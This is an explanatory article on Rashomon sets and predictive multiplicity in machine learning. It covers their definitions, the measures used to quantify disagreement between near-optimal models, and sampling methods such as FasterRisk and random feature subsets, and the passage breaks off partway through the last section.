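# Sampling a Rashomon set: five ways to generate many near-optimal models, compared

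## What a Rashomon set is and why it has to be sampled

A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a chosen family that predict an outcome almost as well as the best one. For most prediction problems, this set is large. Two models in the set can have nearly the same error rate but disagree about a particular person, so whether a bank approves her loan can depend on which model it uses. Nobody can list every model in the set for a neural network, so researchers work with samples.

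A predictive model turns facts about a case, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and past costs, into a prediction, often a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (in a neural network, its weights) so that the predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. The loss measures how bad the fit is. The simplest loss is the error rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all cases. A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers hold some cases back and compute the loss on those as well. They typically use one part of the held-out data, the validation set, to choose between models, and keep another part, the test set, for a final check.

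### Breiman's experiment

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, borrowed it for the situation in which many different models of the same data have about the same minimum error. His easiest example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within 1 percent of the best. Of the three example equations he printed, the first and third share only x8 (with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2), and the second shares no variables with either. Decision trees behaved similarly in his experiments. After removing a random 2–3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

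Later authors mostly retell Breiman's neural network experiment. He trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new, small, random starting weights (the random initialisation). The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, meaning settings of the weights from which no small adjustment would lower the loss. Test error was about the same at all of them, and each "gave a different picture". Breiman spent two sentences on the experiment and did not name the data or say how he told one minimum from another, so the figure of 32 should be treated with caution. The phenomenon is easy to reproduce, though. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, ran an updated version on images, news texts and sound recordings, with a different kind of network for each, and found models with statistically indistinguishable test performance that gave the same item very different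 scores.

### What people want the models for

Breiman worried that if many models fit equally well and each implies a different account of the data, an analyst has no good reason to trust the account she happens to get. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that analysts would not be able to determine which model generated the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, address this problem by computing the highest and lowest reliance on a variable that any near-optimal model in the class can have, rather than measuring one model's reliance. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

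A second use is to measure how arbitrary individual predictions are. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied linear models on a public data set of people scored by COMPAS. A model 1 percent less accurate than the best one disagreed with the best model's predictions for over 17 percent of these people, and for 44 percent the prediction depended on which near-optimal model one picked.

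Others look through the set for a particular member. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the search for less discriminatory models. Under US law, a lender or employer that defends a discriminatory model as a business necessity may still be liable if plaintiffs show that a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose. Still others want to combine the models into one prediction. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) compares this with bagging, the older practice of averaging models trained on random resamples of the data. Resampling lowers the quality of each model, whereas every member of a Rashomon set is good on the full training data. The paper also notes that the members aren't guaranteed to disagree, and averaging models that all agree gains little.

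These uses require different kinds of sample. Someone searching for a less discriminatory model needs to find only one. Someone reporting how widely models vary in their reliance on a variable needs the models that rely on it most and least. Someone averaging across models needs a sample that represents the whole set.

### The definition and the choices inside it

Write H for the class of models under consideration, h for one model in it, L(h) for its loss, h₀ for a reference model and ε for the tolerance. The Rashomon set is

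R(ε) = { h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

or, in words, every model in the class whose loss exceeds the reference model's loss by at most ε. Marx and colleagues use the same definition under the name "ε-level set". The formula is short, but its membership shifts with every symbol in it.

A Rashomon set contains only models from the class H, however well other models predict. H may be narrow, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, or very broad. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, allow a class that mixes linear functions with polynomials. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) deals with sets that span several kinds of model and their hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training.

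Papers also differ in which data they use to compute L. Semenova and colleagues use the training cases, and Jain and colleagues use validation cases. Both results are estimates of the expected loss over all cases that might arise, which nobody can compute. Fisher and colleagues use that expected loss to define a "population" Rashomon set. When data are few, the set based on the sample can differ considerably from the population set. In an illustration with 30 data points, *CASHomon Sets* draws one ellipse for the models close to the true optimum and a different one for the models close to the best fit on the sample.

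Which models belong to a Rashomon set also depends on the choice of loss. A model that gives probability 0.51 to the true outcome in every case has an error rate of zero, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. It would belong to any Rashomon set defined by error rate but to almost none defined by cross-entropy. For this reason, Marx and colleagues warn against measuring conflicts between models with a convenient substitute for the loss one cares about, since the result can be too high or too low.

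Semenova and colleagues use the model in H that best fits the training data as the reference model h₀, so their set contains the near-best models. Fisher and colleagues prefer a reference model that the analyst specifies in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity. The set then contains every model at least about as good as current practice, which may be a much larger collection.

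Marx and colleagues argue that the tolerance ε should exceed zero because a model with slightly higher training error may do better in deployment. They recommend making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best there. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing ε on a confidence interval around the lowest loss, which makes it shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test cases. For a model with a 10 percent error rate, the standard error is about 0.0095 on 1,000 cases and about 0.00095 on 100,000, so a tolerance of 0.01 is about one standard error in the small test and about ten in the large one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a drop in accuracy of 1–3 percent as typical.

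Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 80 papers, find definitions of this type too narrow. Fixing one model class and one prepared data set hides the choices that developers make earlier, and developers seldom select on loss alone. The review proposes instead that two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by less than a threshold on every metric that matters to the developer. The criticism is fair, but the proposed definition does not by itself determine a single set, because model A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart. Comparing every model with one reference model solves this problem, and work that adopts the broader definition tends to bring a reference model back. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) does so as soon as it has to collect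 actual models.

### Why nobody can list the set of a neural network

A neural network's Rashomon set cannot be listed in full because the weights are real numbers. If a network's loss is strictly below the cut-off L(h₀) + ε, a small enough change to any weight keeps it there, since cross-entropy varies continuously with the weights, and there are infinitely many such changes. Most of these neighbours predict nearly the same thing, but listing only the models that differ in substance is also impractical. Hsu and Calmon point out that the number of local minima, the separate valleys Breiman counted, grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Enumeration works only for some simple model classes, and even for sparse decision trees, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) describe the memory and runtime it requires as immense in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*.

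Researchers can obtain an empirical Rashomon set, which consists of the near-optimal models that a particular procedure found. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) defines it as m models from H that all meet the loss condition. The term also has an older meaning, which still causes confusion. Fisher and colleagues and Semenova and colleagues use "empirical" to mean that the loss is computed on a finite data set, but their set contains every qualifying model.

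### Generating candidates and discarding the bad ones

Most samplers produce many candidate models and then discard those whose loss is too high. Suppose five training runs yield models with the following invented losses, and the best one, model A, serves as the reference.

| Model | Loss | ε = 0.01 (cut-off 0.310) | ε = 0.02 (cut-off 0.320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | keep | keep |
| B | 0.304 | keep | keep |
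| C | 0.309 | keep | keep |
| D | 0.318 | discard | keep |
| E | 0.341 | discard | discard |

Doubling the tolerance adds one model. Changing the reference can have the same effect. If the reference is an existing rule with a loss of 0.312, a tolerance of 0.01 puts the cut-off at 0.322 and admits models A to D. Using the best model in the pool as the reference can also admit models that the full set excludes. If the class H contains a network with a loss of 0.285 that none of the five runs reached, the full set's cut-off at ε = 0.01 is 0.295, and none of the five models meets it. An empirical set also misses most of the models in the full set.

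Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) follow the scheme closely in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They train pools of 100 networks that differ only in chosen random factors, take the best network in each pool as the reference, and filter the pool at ten tolerances between 0.001 and 0.03. Trying another ε takes almost no extra compute, because the networks are already trained. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) apply the same idea to fine-tuned language models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, and call it by its statistical name, rejection sampling.

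Hsu and Calmon object that models from random retraining may not disagree much, so a sampler may need a great many of them to find the conflicts that exist. Their alternative, adversarial weight perturbation, adjusts a trained model's weights to raise one individual's score for a given class. It stops when the loss passes the cut-off, so the tolerance limits the search instead of filtering finished models.

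### Where the five methods intervene

Models are built in stages, and one can introduce variation at each stage. Jain and colleagues compare five methods that do this at different stages.

| Stage | What the method varies | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Features | the input variables that a model may use | models |
| Training data | the past cases in the training set, by bootstrap (random draws with replacement) | models |
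| Data order | the sequence of the cases during training | models |
| Weights | the numbers inside an already trained network | models |
| Decision rule | who receives a place, given one model's scores | allocations |

Breiman's regression example belongs in the first row and his trees in the second. For his neural network, he varied the starting weights, which the random seed sets. Jain and colleagues shuffle the data order partly because this approximates that kind of variation with little compute.

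For the first four methods, ε is 0.01, measured from each method's own best model. The feature method uses simple scoring systems with integer coefficients, while the other three use neural networks. Strictly speaking, the samples therefore do not all come from one Rashomon set. This has a limited effect on the comparison because the methods' average validation losses are within about 0.01 of one another.

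The decision-rule method samples decisions rather than models. In the usual top-k selection, the k people with the highest scores get the k places, so one model yields one allocation, a complete list of who is in and who is out. A partial lottery keeps the single model, gives some places to the top scorers and draws the rest at random from people near the cut-off, so every draw can produce a new allocation. An employer with 25 qualified applicants for ten jobs can fill all ten with qualified people in more than 3.2 million ways. The tolerance ε does not affect these draws, because the model and its loss stay the same. Jain and colleagues instead measure utility, the share of selected people who are qualified, which they also compute for the allocations from the other four methods.

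## How to measure whether sampled models differ

Two near-optimal models can differ in their weights, their scores, the yes-or-no predictions based on those scores, the people they select when places are limited, and the features they rely on. Models that differ in one of these ways may not differ in another, so whether a sampler seems to produce varied models depends on what is measured. The result also depends on how the measure combines the models in a sample. Some measures record whether any model disagrees about a person, and others record how often models disagree.

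### Five ways for two models to differ

Different weights are weak evidence that two models differ in any other way. Swapping two units in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 such arrangements. Measuring the size of the Rashomon set doesn't help much either. Semenova and colleagues proposed the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that are near-optimal. When Hsu and Calmon estimated it for networks with millions of weights, almost all their estimates were zero. The set's size is also a poor guide to how much its models disagree. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues on tabular data, networks with different starting weights usually formed smaller empirical Rashomon sets than networks trained on differently ordered data, but they disagreed more.

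How much two models appear to differ can depend on whether we compare their scores or their yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose score is at least 0.5. If one model gives an applicant 0.49 and another gives her 0.51, they lead to opposite decisions although their scores are only 0.02 apart. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) plots two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions and have almost the same loss (0.41 and 0.42), but put the risk of a particular case at 9.3 percent and 40.0 percent. Such a gap wouldn't affect a lender that only approves or refuses loans, but it would matter to one that sets interest rates by risk.

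When places are limited, only the ranking determines who gets one. In this invented example, a programme has two places for four people, and the model predicts "qualified" for a score of 0.5 or more.

| Model | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dee | Predicted qualified | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Ana, Ben, Cai | Ana, Ben |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Ana | Ana, Ben |
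| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Ana, Ben, Cai | Ben, Cai |

Models A and B differ by up to 0.40 in their scores and make opposite predictions for Ben and Cai, but they rank the four people identically and select the same two. Many models can therefore produce only a few different allocations, as Jain and colleagues found with some of their samplers. Models A and C make the same prediction for everyone but select different people, because three people pass the threshold and there are only two places.

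Models can also reach the same predictions from different features. Marx and colleagues draw two equally accurate classifiers that agree on all the training data, although one relies on the first variable and the other on the second. This happens easily when two variables carry nearly the same information, such as a person's income in two successive years. Apicella and colleagues measure it with attribution methods, which give each feature a relevance score for one prediction. For two models that predict the same class, they take the k most relevant features under each and compute

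feature overlap = (number of features in both lists) / k

Here k is the number of features in each list, not the k places in top-k selection. Apicella and colleagues set it at 5 to 25 percent of all features. At 10 percent, two random lists would share about 10 percent of their entries, an overlap of 0.10. The researchers also caution that low overlap does not prove that two models work differently inside, partly because attribution methods can disagree even about a single model.

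### Counting the people affected

Most studies of predictive multiplicity begin with two measures from Marx and colleagues. Let n be the number of people, xᵢ the facts about person i, and h₀ the reference model, which Marx and colleagues call the baseline. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

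The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the position of the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline, so one searches the set separately for each person. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the baseline with one other model, so one searches for the single model that disagrees with the baseline about the most people.

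Marx and colleagues illustrate the gap with 100 cases, split into four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that all achieve the best possible accuracy.

| Group (x₁, x₂) | True outcome | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each model gets exactly one group wrong. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50 percent. For every case, at least two models disagree, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

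Accuracy limits discrepancy because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about her. The share of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline's error rate is R and the other model's is at most R + ε, this sum is at most 2R + ε. In the example, R is 25 percent and ε is zero, and the discrepancy reaches the limit of 50 percent.

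Ambiguity has no comparable limit. Hsu and Calmon imagine 1,000 cases and a tolerance that allows one mistake. If the class is rich enough, it contains, for each case, a model that errs only on that case. Measured against a perfect baseline, ambiguity is then 100 percent, because every case has a near-optimal model that changes its prediction, while discrepancy is 0.1 percent, because no single model changes more than one prediction.

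For linear models, Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity exactly. For each person, they fit the most accurate linear model that makes the opposite prediction, then check whether its error is within the tolerance. If its error is too large, no model in the set makes the opposite prediction for that person. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so researchers instead take the maximum over an empirical Rashomon set.

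"Ambiguity" has more than one definition. Apicella and colleagues drop the baseline and count a person if any two models in the empirical set disagree about her. For predicted classes, the two versions give the same number whenever the baseline belongs to the set, because if two models disagree with each other, at least one must disagree with the baseline. They can differ when the baseline is a rule outside the set. For example, if every sampled model approves an applicant whom the bank's existing rule rejects, only the version with a baseline counts her.

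Other papers depart further from the original definition. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes ambiguity as an average disagreement with the reference model. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) calls the average rate at which near-optimal models disagree with the best one "obscurity". In the example with 1,000 cases, this average is 0.1 percent across the 1,000 imperfect models, whereas ambiguity as Marx and colleagues define it is 100 percent. Figures from different papers can't be compared without checking the formulas.

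When places are limited, Jain and colleagues point to top-k ambiguity, which concerns whether any near-optimal model would put a person among the k highest scores. In the table of four applicants, Ana and Cai get a place under some models but not others, while Ben gets one under every model and Dee under none.

### How often two models disagree

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two models drawn from the sample make different predictions for the same person. If m₁ of the m sampled models predict yes for person i and m₀ predict no, then

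pairwise disagreement = 2·m₁·m₀ / (m(m − 1))

pairwise consistency = 1 − pairwise disagreement

In the example from Marx and colleagues, the four models split three to one in every group, so pairwise disagreement is 2·3·1 / (4·3) = 0.5 for every person. Averaging this over people gives the same number as finding the share of people each pair of models disagrees about, then averaging over pairs.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, call the probability that two models agree on a person's prediction "self-consistency". They trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the COMPAS data. For one person, all 100 models made the same prediction, so self-consistency was 1. For another, the models split evenly, so it was about 0.5, the lowest possible value for a large sample. A single model would have given each person a prediction without revealing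 this difference.

Banerjee and colleagues stress that models with high consistency can agree and all be wrong. Error rates still help indicate how much disagreement to expect. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models disagree, on average, about as often as each of them errs. If each model has a 10 percent error rate, we would expect two models to disagree on about 10 percent of cases on average, roughly half the maximum that their error rates permit. A sampler whose models have this error rate but disagree on only 1 percent of cases probably explores less than fresh training runs would.

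Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to allocations and compute the probability that a person receives the same outcome in two random allocations. If a sampler selects person i in a share pᵢ of a large number of draws, that person's consistency is pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². With 250 places for 1,000 people, a pure lottery selects everyone with probability 0.25 and gives the lowest possible average consistency, 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. When half of the people receive places, the minimum is 0.5. An average consistency of 0.70 is therefore close to that of a pure lottery when a quarter of the people receive places, but further from it when half do.

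### How far the scores spread

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure the spread with the viable prediction range, the lowest and highest score that any model in the Rashomon set gives to a person:

viable prediction range = [ min over h in R(ε) of h(xᵢ), max over h in R(ε) of h(xᵢ) ]

Even when scores range from 0.10 to 0.85, there may be scores in between that no model gives. These ranges can be used to compute versions of ambiguity and discrepancy for scores. A model conflicts with the baseline when their scores differ by at least a chosen threshold δ. The choice of δ depends on the application, since a 5-point change in risk may matter for one medical treatment but not for another.

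With a threshold of this kind, it matters whether models are compared with a baseline or with each other, even if the baseline belongs to the set. Suppose the baseline predicts 0.50 for a person, two other models predict 0.38 and 0.62, and the threshold δ is 0.20. Neither model conflicts with the baseline, since each differs from it by 0.12, but the two conflict with each other because they differ by 0.24.

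Rashomon Capacity, the measure that Hsu and Calmon propose, also works for more than two classes. It treats the choice of model as a message and the predicted class as the signal that a receiver sees. If all models give a person the same probabilities, the signal reveals nothing about which model produced it. The more the probabilities differ, the more it reveals. Information theory calls the maximum amount of information, in bits, the capacity of a channel. Write h(xᵢ) for the list of class probabilities that model h gives to person i. Then

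C = max over P of min over q of E[ D(h(xᵢ) ‖ q) ]

Rashomon Capacity = 2^C

Here P is a set of weights on the models, E is the average under those weights, and q is a central list of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(h ‖ q) measures how far a model's scores h are from q by adding up h_c·log₂(h_c/q_c) over the classes c. For each set of weights, one finds the q closest to the models' scores on average, and then one chooses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum.) The result ranges from 1, when all models give the same scores, to the number of classes, when every class has some model that assigns it probability 1.

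Hsu and Calmon compare three models that give a class probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 with two models that give it 0.85 and 0.10. The capacity is 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two, so the smaller set has the larger capacity. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of almost exactly 1, but when they are converted to predictions, the capacity rises to 2, the maximum for two classes. Hsu and Calmon argue that measures based on predictions can therefore exaggerate multiplicity, and they recommend reporting capacity for both scores and predictions. This is sensible because even a small difference in scores can determine whether an applicant is refused.

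Hsu and Calmon also prove that, however large the Rashomon set, producing a person's full capacity takes no more models than there are classes. With two classes, capacity depends only on the person's lowest and highest scores, so it just restates the viable prediction range on another scale. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small when scores vary a lot. For example, the two risk estimates of 9.3 and 40.0 percent that Watson-Daniels and colleagues plotted have a capacity of only 1.07. Capacity also gives more weight to differences between scores near 0 or 1. Scores of 0.01 and 0.11 yield 1.027, while 0.45 and 0.55 yield 1.005.

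### Counting unique allocations

The number of unique allocations is the number of different lists of selected people among the m lists a sampler produces. It is easy to explain, and Jain and colleagues use it to compare samplers. But a change in one person's outcome counts as much as a change in everyone's.

When 1,000 candidates compete for 250 places, replacing one selected person with an unselected one creates a new allocation but leaves 998 outcomes unchanged. Each allocation has 250 × 750 = 187,500 others one such swap away. A sampler could return 1,000 of these, and no two would differ in more than four outcomes. Another sampler might return only two allocations that have no selected person in common, and these would differ in 500 outcomes. Counting unique allocations would rank the first sampler higher, even though its allocations differ much less.

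A more realistic case has 240 people who are always selected, 740 who never are, and 20 near the cut-off who compete for the last ten places. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten people from 20. If all of them are equally likely, 1,000 draws will typically contain about 997 unique allocations. Yet the outcome never changes for 98 percent of the candidates, and average pairwise consistency is 0.99.

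Consistency is easier to translate into outcomes. A value of 0.97 means that two random allocations differ, on average, in 3 percent of outcomes, or for 30 of 1,000 people. Since the number of places is fixed, 15 people lose a place and 15 gain one.

The count of unique allocations also cannot exceed the number of draws. If every draw gives a different allocation, a sampler that changes two outcomes at a time gets the same count as one that changes 200, given the same number of draws. Two of the five methods in the healthcare comparison reach this limit in at least some settings. Below the limit, the count still depends on the number of draws, so a method that kept 1,674 models had more chances to find new allocations than one that kept 959. Comparing methods at equal numbers of draws would remove this advantage, but the count would still be limited by the number of draws.

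Dividing the count by the number of possible allocations doesn't rescue it. If n′ of n people are qualified and a reference allocation gives k′ of its k places to qualified people, the number of allocations with the same utility is

C(n′, k′) · C(n − n′, k − k′)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Jain and colleagues calculate that with 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, of which 21 go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10^19 equal-utility allocations. Any sample that a computer can store is a negligible share of that number. The count is most useful when it is low: 30 unique allocations from 1,000 models show that nearly all the differences between those models vanish in the selection.

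### Worst cases and averages

The measures also differ in whether the frequency of each model in the sample affects the result.

| Measure | What it compares | How it combines the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | predictions, or scores with a threshold | worst case for each person |
| Top-k ambiguity | selection among the top k | worst case for each person |
| Discrepancy | predictions, or scores with a threshold | worst case over whole models |
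| Viable prediction range | scores | worst case for each person |
| Rashomon Capacity | scores or predictions | worst case for each person |
| Pairwise disagreement and consistency | predictions or allocations | average over pairs |
| Variance of scores | scores | average over models |
| Unique allocations | allocations | number of distinct results |

Suppose 999 of 1,000 sampled models approve an applicant and one refuses her. She counts fully towards ambiguity, but her pairwise disagreement is only 0.002. If the sampler produced the refusing model half of the time, her pairwise disagreement would rise to about 0.5, but ambiguity would not change. Rashomon Capacity is also a worst-case measure. Its formula contains an average, but the weights are chosen to maximise the spread of the models' predictions, regardless of how often the sampler produced each model.

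Samples with the same average consistency can affect very different numbers of people. In the example with 20 people near the cut-off, consistency is 0.99 and only those 20 people's outcomes ever change. If a sampler instead selected each of 250 favourites 99 percent of the time and each of the other 750 people once in 300 draws, consistency would again be 0.99, but over enough draws every candidate would both win and lose a place. Apicella and colleagues therefore also plot pairwise disagreement for each person, which shows whether it is concentrated in a few cases.

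An average over sampled models also depends on how often each model is drawn, which the definition of a Rashomon set doesn't specify. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe self-consistency as a property of the distribution of models that a learning process produces. For a bank that retrains its model every month, this is a natural distribution, and the average indicates how often an applicant's prediction would change if the bank trained again on similar data. Worst-case measures are better suited to adversarial weight perturbation, which searches for extreme scores. How often a prediction appears in its output mostly reflects which people and classes the researcher chose to target.

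A worst-case measure depends on finding rare models, so it can rise but never fall as a sample grows. Estimating it closely does not always require a huge sample, however. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that ambiguity levelled off early in experiments on employment data when the models varied in both their training data and their parameters. In another test, small sets of models came close to the values from roughly 2 million decision trees.

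## Varying the features a model may use

To get near-optimal models that disagree, a developer can train each one on a different subset of the available features. The method needs data with more features than a good prediction requires, which is common because correlated features can substitute for one another.

### How one feature replaces another

This example uses 1,000 invented loan applicants. The bank knows whether each applicant's income was above a certain level last year, and whether it was above that level the year before.

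| Income above the level | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| both years | 450 | 360 |
| last year only | 50 | 27 |
| the year before only | 50 | 23 |
| neither year | 450 | 90 |

A model that uses only last year's income predicts repayment for the 500 people who were above the level that year. It is wrong about 226 applicants, or 22.6 percent. A model that uses only the earlier year's income is wrong about 234, or 23.4 percent, so both belong to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 0.01. Using both years wouldn't reduce the error, because the first model already makes the best prediction for every row of the table. Yet the two models make opposite predictions for the 100 applicants whose income crossed the level. For someone who was above it only last year, the first model gives a 77 percent chance of repaying and the second gives 23 percent.

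More data would not necessarily remove this conflict. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) separates multiplicity caused by noise, which fades as the sample grows, from multiplicity with structural causes, which persists. With 1,000 applicants, the two models disagree on 100 people. One model is right on 54 of them and the other on 46, a gap that noise could explain. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the split would be 5,400 to 4,600, and the bank would know which model is better. But the worse model would still be within the tolerance and would still refuse people whom the better one approves.

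### FasterRisk

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that produces a pool of risk scores with different features. Jain and colleagues use it for the feature method in their comparison. A risk score is a linear model simple enough to calculate by hand. Each feature that applies to a person adds or subtracts a few points, and a table converts the total into a risk. Doctors have used one, the Apgar score, to assess newborns since the 1950s. FasterRisk allows at most k features, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5. Finding the best such score is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, so the algorithm looks for a close approximation in three steps.

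First, it looks for one good model with ordinary decimal coefficients. Starting from a model with no features, it tries each feature in turn, finds the coefficient that lowers the loss most, and keeps the ten most promising candidates. It refits those ten, tries adding a second feature to each, keeps the ten best two-feature models, and continues until the models have k features. This beam search assumes a good model with five features contains a good model with four, so it can miss features that are useful only in combination.

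Next, it builds the pool. It removes one feature from the best model and picks the 50 unused features to which the loss is most sensitive. It puts each of these in the empty place, refits the coefficients, and keeps the new model if

L(new model) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(best model)

It then repeats this for every other feature in the model. A model with five features therefore yields at most 250 alternatives.

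The tolerance here is a proportion of the best model's loss, and the default of 0.3 is loose. On a data set that uses mammogram findings to predict whether a breast lesion is malignant, the scores that Liu and colleagues print have an average loss of about 0.47 per patient. A 30 percent margin allows a loss of up to 0.61, not far from the 0.69 from giving every patient a 50 percent chance of malignancy. Anyone who wants a Rashomon set in the usual sense has to filter the pool again, as Jain and colleagues do.

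Finally, the algorithm turns the decimals into whole points. Plain rounding can ruin a model. Liu and colleagues give the example of the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying them by 3.45 first gives 5.00, 3.00, 2.86, 1.62, 0.79 and 0.52. These round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so all six features survive and roughly keep their relative sizes. The risk formula then divides by the multiplier m:

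risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points + w₀) / m))

where w₀ is a constant. FasterRisk tries 20 multipliers for each model in the pool and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It rounds one coefficient at a time, each time choosing the coefficient and direction that add least to an upper bound on the loss, given the rounding errors so far. Rounding harms some models more than others, so the best score can come from a model that was not the best beforehand. This is probably why the pool improved even the single best score on some data sets, particularly COMPAS.

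### What a swap changes

Two of the mammogram scores differ in only one of their five features. Both give 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin and 3 for an age of at least 60. The fifth feature is an oval shape, worth −2, in the first score and an age of at least 45, worth 1, in the second. Their test AUCs (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) are 0.853 and 0.859, but they can rank two patients in opposite orders. For example, suppose neither patient has any of the four shared features. If one is 45 to 59 with an oval shape and the other is under 45 without one, the first score ranks the older patient lower and the second ranks her higher.

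| Patient | Risk, score with oval shape | Risk, score with age ≥ 45 |
|---|---|---|
| aged 50, oval lesion | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| aged 40, lobular lesion | 35.2% | 27.8% |

If a clinic had one urgent appointment left, the choice of score would decide which of them got it.

Other swaps change almost nothing. For a data set of 20,000 people in the Netherlands, Liu and colleagues turned each numerical variable into yes-or-no features, one for each possible threshold, so that eight variables became 2,024 features. Ten of the 12 best scores in one pool use the same conditions with the same points, except for the threshold on a defendant's age at the first criminal case. One score uses a threshold of 22.83 years and another uses 23.27. The algorithm treats these as different features, but the scores differ only for the few defendants whose first case fell between the two ages. For them, one point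 can still change the predicted risk of a new charge from 50 to 63 percent.

Every alternative in the pool also keeps all but one of the starting model's features, so any two five-feature models share at least three. A single run cannot find two models that share no features, such as some of Breiman's regression equations.

### Drawing subsets at random

Choosing feature subsets at random doesn't require a starting model. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) trained each of 100 decision trees on all the training cases but only a random half of the features, holding the others at a constant such as zero. The trees then voted on each new case. Ho also measured pairwise consistency, under another name, as how often two trees agreed on a test case, averaged over all 4,950 pairs.

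| Data set | Features | Agreement, random features | Agreement, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 180 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Letters | 16 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the first two data sets, varying the features produced much more disagreement than varying the training cases. But Ho did not discard inaccurate trees, and the bootstrap trees were sometimes individually more accurate. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore come from trees that a Rashomon filter would remove. Ho expected the method to work best on data with many redundant features and advised caution when there are few.

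Smaller subsets produce more varied models but are more likely to leave out essential features. When a further test on the DNA data drew new features at every split of a tree, agreement fell from 0.88 with 135 features to 0.71 with 12. If a good prediction needs four particular features out of 100, about 6 percent of random subsets of 50 contain all four, compared with about 0.005 percent of subsets of at most ten.

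That last figure comes from Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, who also work out how many draws such a search requires. If each draw contains the needed features with probability P, then finding them at least once with probability α takes

number of draws = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − P)

For P = 0.00005 and α = 0.95, this is about 60,000 draws.

They accept this drawback in their method, the Rashomon Ensemble. They train 100,000 decision trees on random feature subsets and keep those that perform about as well as a reference model, such as one that uses every feature. For each remaining tree, they compute SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. They cluster trees with similar values, choose a representative tree from each cluster, and add features to it as long as this improves the ensemble and the tree still fits its cluster. The finished trees then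 make a joint prediction.

Zuin and Veloso tested ensembles of up to 50 trees on nine public data sets, against eight other methods.

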